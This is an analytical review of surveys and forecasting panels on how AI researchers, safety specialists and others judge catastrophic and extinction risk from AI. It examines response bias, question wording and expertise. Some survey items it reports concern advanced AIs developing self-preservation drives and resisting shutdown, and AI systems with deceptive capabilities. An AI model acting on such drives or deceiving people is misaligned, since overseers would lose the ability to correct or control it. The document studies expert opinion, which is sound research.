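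O'Donovan and colleagues found a few differences between sectors. Researchers in firms agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7%, against 4% in universities) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry, and almost none named the environment. The result on hype fits poorly with the view that company staff repeat whatever raises the share price. The team does not report a gap between sectors on existential risk, but only about 126 people in the whole survey named it, so a gap would have to be very large to show up.

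Small differences in these data may be due to chance. Fifty categories of worry and five ways of dividing the respondents allow about 250 comparisons, and about a dozen of those would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. The team tested only selected comparisons and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. The difference in worry about hype (p = .00002) would remain significant after such a correction, but the two-point difference in worry about jobs might not.

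In the UCL survey, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers wanted explicit permission for the use of training data, and O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. An early report of the results shows how a small gap can be presented as reflecting a group's interests. Tech Brew (2025) described AI industry staff as more willing than the British public to let companies train models on any publicly available data, by 25% to 20%, and contrasted them with academics, who it said wanted explicit permission.

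The bigger limitation is that both surveys put everyone in industry in one group, from people at OpenAI to people who build fraud detectors for banks. People in the debate are most suspicious of the influence of companies racing to build the most capable models. Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and over three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. We therefore can't learn from either survey whether staff at the leading companies think differently.

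Gieryn's theory of boundary work predicts that scientists facing regulation will blame other people's misuse of their work. The UCL results give it some support. Nearly a quarter of answers to the open question mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues comment that this familiar framing treats the technology and its makers as neutral. But two thirds of respondents also agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, which suggests that they weren't only trying to shift the blame.

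### Country, gender and interest in the subject

The most consistent difference between groups is by where researchers studied, not by rank or employer. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about eleven years sooner than the others, and Grace's team had found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The Asia-educated researchers also gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment, against 5% for people educated in North America or Europe. This gap in risk estimates is less certain, because the median answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes was 5% for every region. Researchers educated in Asia might give a higher estimate because they expect less time to make powerful AI safe.

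"Country" here means where a person studied as an undergraduate. A researcher who earned a first degree in Beijing and then spent fifteen years at a Californian company counts as Asian. If the gap is real, it suggests that something from before researchers began their careers still affects their answers.

Women were a small minority, around one in ten of the researchers whose details Grace's team looked up and 18% of the UCL sample. In the Grace survey they gave lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Kahan and colleagues' work on the American public suggests that women would be more worried, but women who choose a career in AI may be unlike women in general. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry, against 4% of men, and women agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted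 something like this from feminist sociology, arguing that people whom a field marginalises see different problems in it. On this evidence, gender is more closely connected with which harms researchers notice than with how much harm they expect.

Concern was also higher among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question. They gave extinction a median probability of 9%, against 5% for people who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues also report a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group giving extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, against 34% of the others. The 71% figure must be wrong or mislabelled, because they also report a median of 5% for that group on the same question. As they acknowledge, even the smaller gap doesn't show whether thinking about the question makes people worry or being worried leads them to think about it.

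In the UCL survey, respondents' views differed more clearly by their beliefs about the technology than by their jobs. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of the first group named hype, compared with 10% of the second. Yet the people who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the belief does not put them all on one side of the debate.

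### A 10% chance, but not the greatest worry

The same researchers could easily produce both O'Donovan and colleagues' 3% and Grace's extinction figures, because the two questions measure different things. Critics of the extinction figures cite the 3%, and O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to AI safety's interest in long-term, speculative risks. To see how both results could arise, suppose that 100 researchers answer both questions as follows.

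| Researchers | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | Existential risk |
| 35 | 15% | Something else, such as misinformation |
| 20 | 5% | Something else |
| 42 | 2% | Something else |

Here 38 of the 100 give at least 10%, and 58 give at least 5%. The median is 5% and the mean is 8.6%. These numbers almost exactly match those Grace and colleagues published, yet only three people in a hundred name existential risk first.

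The 35 people in the second row think there is roughly a 15% chance of something like human extinction, but when asked what worries them most, they mention fake videos. One explanation is that people worry more about harms that are certain and close. A researcher may be sure that misinformation is already doing damage and regard extinction as a remote possibility that little can be done about. A less charitable explanation is that these respondents never thought carefully about the 15% figure, because anyone who weighed harms by their size and likelihood would rank a 15% chance of extinction far above misinformation.

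Both explanations are probably true of some respondents. When Grace's team asked about concern directly, the answers were similar to those from UCL. Of eleven scenarios, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Grace's questions include severe disempowerment alongside extinction. Adding these four categories to the 3% for existential risk gives at most 12%, and less if some answers fell into two categories. A large majority would still be worried mainly about something else, but the combined group would be slightly larger than malicious use,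 the largest single category.

It seems normal for AI scientists to see both great danger and great benefit in AI. *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (Bao, Calice and Brossard, 2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them statistically by how much risk and benefit they saw. According to the UCL summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was ambivalent, seeing high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 25.3%. The study also examined whether a person's group was related to political ideology, news habits and deference to scientific authority. The result for deference would matter a good deal here, since it concerns whether people form their views by trusting those with standing, but the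 summary gives only the sizes of the groups.

### Whether to ask researchers for forecasts

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk, and doubted that many respondents were doing one.

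His point about the assumption is fair for the question on good and bad outcomes, but it does not explain the high numbers. The three questions on extinction contain no such assumption. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 10% chance of extinction if they do, should answer 10% to the question with the assumption and about 5% to the extinction questions. But more respondents gave at least 10% on the extinction questions (41% to 51%) than on the question with the assumption (38%).

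The data support Dietterich. Some respondents estimated the probability of extinction from any future advances in AI, while others estimated the probability of extinction from humans being unable to control AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the median was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each group answered only one version, but mentioning a loss of control seems to have doubled the typical answer.

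Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone, and that vague talk of extinction distracts from existing problems.

The UCL team objects to the whole approach. It argues that Grace's survey treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. It also notes that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. The forecasting record gives some support to the first complaint. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about twenty years after it wrote a best-selling novel, and so in the 2040s at the earliest. AI had resolved one of the biggest open problems by late 2026.

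In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace agrees with critics that the forecasts are unreliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that claim. Second, policy rests on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She answers criticism of the survey's framing by pointing out that half the respondents were asked about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. She answers criticism of its funding by saying that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please the funders, and that much of it was spent on paying respondents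 in order to reduce bias.

Her first reason is the better one, because it requires only that many researchers take the danger seriously, which would remain true after any plausible correction to the figures. Her second reason justifies listening to researchers, but not treating 5% as a measurement. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, because some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind. Newspaper headlines tend to omit this caveat.

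O'Donovan and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, and that their results therefore support the idea that "distance lends enchantment". Their survey shows that researchers disagree, but people who disagree can each be quite sure of their views, and they did not ask respondents how certain they were. They also did not survey the executives and investors who, according to MacKenzie's account of the certainty trough, should be the most certain.

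### The people who did not answer

A survey has response bias when the people who answer it hold different views from those who do not. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of her results, a reader called lilly suggested that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk and so may never have opened the survey.

If worried researchers are more likely to reply, a survey could greatly overstate how common their view is. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 researchers (20%) would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and that 28.5% of them reply, compared with 11.6% of the other 8,000. The survey then receives 570 answers from the worried group and 928 from the rest. The response rate is 15%, and 38% of respondents give at least a 10% chance. Both figures match the real survey, although the true share in this example is 20%.

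That result would require worried researchers to be about two and a half times as likely to reply as the others. The largest difference in reply rates that Grace's team measured was between academics and industry researchers, a ratio of about 1.6. If opinion affected replies that much, the true share of researchers who see at least a one in ten chance of disaster would be about 27%, noticeably lower than the survey's figure but still more than a quarter.

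AI Impacts has several arguments that the real imbalance was small. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who started it reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. The best argument is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought, hardly any of whom can have taken part because they cared about extinction. This more or less rules out the suspicion that committed members of the AI safety community produced the headline figure, but not a milder bias in which researchers who find the subject silly delete the email and those who find it vaguely interesting click on it.

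Dietterich's refusal shows that some people decline to take part because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to explain why. Only twelve did so, and two of them cited consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts thinks such motives might account for about a tenth of refusals, though it doubts the figure is that high. Twelve people are too few to settle how common these motives are. One known bias has the opposite effect, lowering the survey's overall estimates of extinction risk, because researchers educated in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates.

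The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem, and its team accepts that some self-selection is likely. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%; both are correct but count different groups. Of the 99,516 people who received an invitation, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 (4.3%) remained after the team removed those without a recorded consent. Nobody knows which way the missing 95% would have moved the results. Researchers irritated by talk of doom might have been especially willing to answer a survey that asked about other things.

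An extreme case comes from a public event at Harvard, where the organisers asked the audience a version of Grace's extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% before the event, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The paper offers several reasons for the gap, including changes to the wording and two years of progress in AI, but the obvious one is that people who attend an event about AI risk are already worried about it.

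Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, it would leave out people who never joined the profession. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many optimists, because people who expect little from a technology seldom make a career of it. People who expected AI to end in disaster might also have chosen other work.

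### Whom each survey admits as an expert

Choosing whom to invite means deciding who is an expert. For an early survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. Grace's team instead used a simple, transparent rule, inviting researchers who had published at leading venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that this left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. It also leaves out much of the AI safety field, whose members often publish on blogs. The rule therefore includes an image-recognition specialist with one paper at the right conference, but may exclude someone who has spent a decade studying what AI could mean for humanity's survival.

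| Survey | Who counts as an expert | Respondents | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Probability of extinction-level outcomes, among much else |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints, including scientists who apply AI and social scientists who study it | 4,260 | Benefits, harms and their one greatest worry |
| Bao and colleagues | Corresponding authors of AI articles in a database of journals | 2,352 | Size of risks and benefits |
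| AAAI | Members of the association | 475 | Research priorities and routes to AGI |
| Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | People selected for their work on AI risk | 272 | Probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks |

The last survey in the table, by Saeri and colleagues, has the most alarming numbers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. In late 2025, specialists from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The panel gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities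 such as deception and weapons design. Even with practical safeguards, the panel estimated that five risks would stay above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment with inequality.

The Delphi study's 21.5% and Grace's 5% are not comparable, so they don't show that people who specialise in AI risk are four times as worried as ordinary researchers. A catastrophe in the Delphi study means, for example, a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and investors can lose more than that in a bad week on the stock market. The Delphi figures also cover five years, and they are means, which a few very high answers can raise. The study can't separate selection from the other explanations, because people who think AI is harmless rarely take up work on its harms. Its anonymous rounds are meant to stop panellists from deferring to famous members, but they also let each panellist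 see what the others consider a normal answer.

How pollsters define an expert affects both the questions they ask and the answers they get. AAAI asked its members about the direction of their own field, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,013 people Pew classed as AI experts. They were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) instead surveyed national security professionals, including retired generals or admirals and former senior officials. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Few of these professionals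 could train a model, but on Collins and Evans's view they may know more than most machine learning researchers about how rival governments behave.

AI researchers tend to see understanding AI risk as a matter for their own field. In Grace's survey, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, even though most respondents gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether computer scientists are the best-placed people to understand the risks of AI, and found similar levels of agreement in firms, universities and the public sector. On this question, researchers' shared discipline seems to matter more than their employers.

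### Since 2024

Both large surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results only as coming soon. There are signs that opinion has shifted. In October 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two questions differ, and the samples may too, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

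The large surveys cannot identify staff at the leading companies, but some of these employees have stated their views publicly. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatures show that many insiders are worried, but not whether they are more worried than academics, because the signatories were not a random sample.

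## Safety specialists compared with other AI researchers

The large surveys recruited AI researchers in general, so they cannot show whether people who specialise in AI safety judge the danger differently. In the few smaller studies that allow a comparison, safety specialists are more worried than other researchers. But these studies include very few specialists, who may have been worried before they learned anything about the subject.

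### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

Computer scientists disagreed about the danger of AI long before there was an AI safety community. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs thought the risk was negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

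Müller and Bostrom, who describe that poll, compared four groups of experts forty years later. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, as they did in Grace's later survey.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean chance of an extremely good outcome | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
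|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| People at AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 28% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 31% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 20% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom call the conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical". These labels don't fit well, since Müller and Bostrom also say that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences did technical work. Those people were distinguished by their commitment to general AI as a goal. They gave the highest probability of catastrophe, although Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition implies that they should have dismissed warnings about general AI. They may have expected AI to change more, for better or worse. Their median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level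 machines was 90%, compared with 50% among the most cited authors.

Professional standing explains little here. The most cited authors had far more of it than ordinary members of the Greek association, but the two groups gave similar answers (8% and 6%).

Recruitment may explain more, since Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences. People in those groups knew who was asking, and they replied more often. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents and got three answers, too few to show what the rest thought. The overall mean of 18% also depends on the mix of groups. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, while the Greek researchers and the most cited authors together average about 7%.

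### Field's survey

Field published a more detailed comparison in January 2025, based on a survey conducted during a fellowship at ERA:AI, a summer research programme in Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship, who made up most of the safety group.

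Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used the language model Claude to extract AI researchers' objections to arguments about AI risk from 42 interview transcripts, then reworded the main objections as statements. Field's questions therefore came largely from the sceptics' side, whereas Dietterich thought Grace's did not.

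The last column of the table, which is not Field's, divides the gap between safety researchers and academics by its estimated standard error. The standard error is roughly how much such a gap would typically vary by chance.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.6 |
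| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 3.1 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 2.5 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.5 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.1 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 1.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 1.2 |
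| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.9 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.3 |

### How much seven people can show

Field gives the groups as percentages: 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. These percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, but no whole numbers of people out of 111. The group sizes are inferred, but they are plausible because Field reports that 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Only seven of the eight safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7). The academics' averages fit 55 people.

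Ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 across all respondents. With seven people in one group and 55 in the other, the standard error of the gap between the group means is about 1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/55), or 0.48. The gap is 3.27 − 1.57 = 1.70, about three and a half times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. For self-preservation drives, the gap is 3.71 − 3.35 = 0.36 and its standard error is about 0.41, so two groups with identical views could easily differ by that much.

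With nine comparisons, the usual threshold of two standard errors is too low, and a cautious one would be a little under three. Only the gaps on overstated risks and on turning AIs off exceed it. The gap between academics and industry staff on overstated risks, 0.30, is smaller than its standard error, so Field's data give no reason to think that company staff are more dismissive than academics.

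These calculations treat the seven as a random sample of safety researchers, but most belonged to the same fellowship as Field. People who apply to the same programme and spend time there together are likely to resemble one another more than safety researchers in general do. The survey is convincing evidence that this small group disagreed with the academics, but it can't show how large the gap would be for the safety staff of Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

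Academics accepted almost as readily as safety specialists that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, which is a central claim of safety theory. But the academics were much more confident that people could switch such a system off. If a larger survey found the same pattern, the two groups would disagree mainly about whether people can keep control of AIs that have such drives, and less about whether the drives will appear.

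Most academics also doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. AI has since succeeded in original mathematics, which favours the safety researchers' answer, although mathematics is only part of scientific and technical research.

### Two camps or a single scale

Field concludes that AI experts fall into two camps. People in the "AI as controllable tool" camp think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can turn off any system that misbehaves. They tend to want AGI soon. People in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" camp expect AIs to try to preserve themselves and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with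 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built.

The evidence for the two camps is that respondents' answers to pairs of questions are correlated. This shows that the beliefs go together, but not that people divide into two groups. The correlations would look much the same if respondents were spread along a single scale from unworried to very worried, with most near the middle.

Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both and do not fit neatly into either camp. The two views are consistent, because someone can think that campaigners exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

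### Knowing the terms and worrying

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. The table shows the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
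| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing which variables directly depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

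All of Field's respondents knew something about machine learning algorithms, and nearly all knew something about logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Twenty-one percent knew the safety concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it. Field's abstract therefore overstates the ignorance of safety concepts when it reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

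People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with that concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

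Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, cites the survey as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their exposure to safety ideas. The survey data do not support that causal claim.

One problem is that the comparison includes the safety researchers. Their average of 1.29 on turning AIs off means that none of the seven agreed with the statement. Suppose that about 20 of the people who rated it knew scalable oversight well, including all seven safety researchers. Then the 15% who agreed are three people, all from the other 13, and the rate among familiar people outside AI safety is 23%. That is still below 41%, but with only 13 people the difference could be chance. Much of the link between familiarity and concern may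 therefore be the link between working in AI safety and being concerned, which would also appear if people who were already concerned were more likely to go into AI safety.

Familiarity with a term is also a poor measure of whether someone has considered the argument it names. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop self-preservation drives, although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the standard term for the reasoning behind that claim. They could have worked out the idea themselves or got it from interviews, films and news stories, where it often appears, without learning a term that is mainly useful to people who read the safety literature.

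People who know the technical terms of astrology are presumably more likely to believe in it, and people who know those of climate science more likely to worry about global warming, because people study subjects they find worthwhile. This correlation appears whether or not the subject is sound, so it cannot show whether the sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

Field also found that safety researchers, like the most concerned respondents, knew slightly less than others about some machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. A sceptic who used Field's reasoning to argue that alarm comes from not understanding machine learning would have an equally weak case, because the differences were slight. Markov random fields are also a poor test of whether someone understands modern AI, since 44% of academics knew little or nothing about them. Field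 quotes Yampolskiy's view that expertise in one branch of AI doesn't make someone an expert on safety, and judging by the figures, each group seems to know mainly its own subject.

### A few minutes of reading

An experiment can separate learning from selection by letting chance decide who learns what. Field assigned each respondent at random to one of four short readings:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the danger of AI with the wrong goals
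- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning about several technologies
- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. People who read very different texts responded in similar ways. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

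This experiment is the survey's best evidence on whether information changes minds, and it neither supports nor refutes the learning explanation. With 87 people and four readings, each text had only about 22 readers. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the experiment could easily have missed any difference between two readings smaller than about two thirds of a point. A reading of under five minutes also covers very little of what a safety researcher learns in a year.

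Field thinks people may be defensive about their beliefs and find them hard to revise, which would fit Kahan's theory. But some respondents gave reasons for being unmoved. One objected that the reading extrapolated from past data, and said that if trends could predict the future, investing in the stock market would be easy. This respondent had understood the argument and disagreed with it, whether or not the objection is a good one.

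### After an hour of argument

Researchers who spent much longer on the arguments often remained unconvinced too. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Field drew the nine statements from some of these interviews. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers said whether they thought each argument was valid.

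People who rejected the arguments in these interviews had just heard them from someone who could answer questions, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain scepticism. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were only slightly more sympathetic. Believing that AGI would ever arrive seemed to be almost a precondition for concern. Similarly, people in the UCL survey who thought AGI was inevitable tended to be more worried.

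Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. An hour of conversation may have more effect than a few minutes of reading. But the study had no comparison group, the researchers were judging their own reactions, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs doesn't necessarily mean more concern. None of those who reported new actions had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment.

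Among the researchers interviewed, those who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). This is the opposite of what the simple form of Bourdieu's theory predicts. Researchers in universities and industry did not differ much.

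These results may not hold up. The analysis tested many correlations without correcting for their number, and a result as strong as the one for university rank would survive correction for at most about 25 correlations. Gates's invitation did not mention AI safety, which should have reduced one kind of selection bias, but usually fewer than 5% of the people approached replied. Gates thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people who had time to talk. Such people may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that an argument is bad.

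### Whose writing persuades machine learning researchers

In a separate pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns showed eight introductory pieces on AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They generally preferred technical pieces that machine learning researchers had written for their peers. Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI*, which argues that AI systems change in kind as they grow, came first. Essays and talks by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that are popular within the AI safety community came last. Field mistakenly attributes these results to the interviews.

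In their comments, the researchers asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk. This looks like boundary work, but it could also be a reasonable preference for evidence over thought experiments.

The ranking does not follow the authors' standing closely. Russell, one of the best-known people in AI, came only fifth, though Field's respondents preferred Russell's piece to the three alternatives offered. A recorded talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second. It described what other machine learning researchers had said in the interviews, and may have been persuasive because they were the audience's colleagues. The participants also knew that Gates was running the study.

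Commenters on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly discuss existential risk, so machine learning researchers could like them without accepting anything controversial. The lowest-ranked pieces argue directly that AI poses this risk, and the researchers may have objected to that conclusion regardless of who wrote it.

One reader proposed swapping the authors' names, so that some researchers would read Cotra's essay under the name of an eminent machine learning professor. If they found it more rigorous and less speculative, the name alone would have changed their judgement. Gates agreed that status seemed important but thought the team probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to run the test.

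## Forecasting panels: computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers

Forecasting panels ask people to spend longer on their answers than surveys of AI researchers do. Members give probabilities for precisely defined events, write down their reasons, and often earn money for accuracy, whereas survey organisers rarely check later who was right. Panel organisers also recruit people from outside machine learning, so their results can be used to compare professions.

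The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran the three main projects: a tournament in 2022, a small collaboration between people with opposing views in 2023, and a panel that has answered monthly surveys since 2025. Panel members' professions had little to do with how fast they expected AI to progress. But in the tournament, specialists in existential risk gave much higher probabilities of extinction than skilled forecasters without that background.

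### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were either specialists in dangers to humanity or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts who mostly had no specialist training in the subject. Many superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Participants made forecasts alone and then argued about them in teams, with prizes for persuading others. These were their median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

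| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', but the answers from the other two groups of experts make it doubtful that people who understand AI worry more about it. Specialists in nuclear weapons and disease gave almost the same answer as the AI experts, and people who study existential risk in general gave the highest.

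Specialists were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median for extinction from any cause as 6%, compared with 1% for superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases too. The institute notes that the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, but this holds only in percentage points. A reader who commented on the announcement calculated that specialists put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4, while the ratio for AI is 7.9. Much of the gap over AI therefore seems to reflect a general difference in how the two groups judge extreme dangers.

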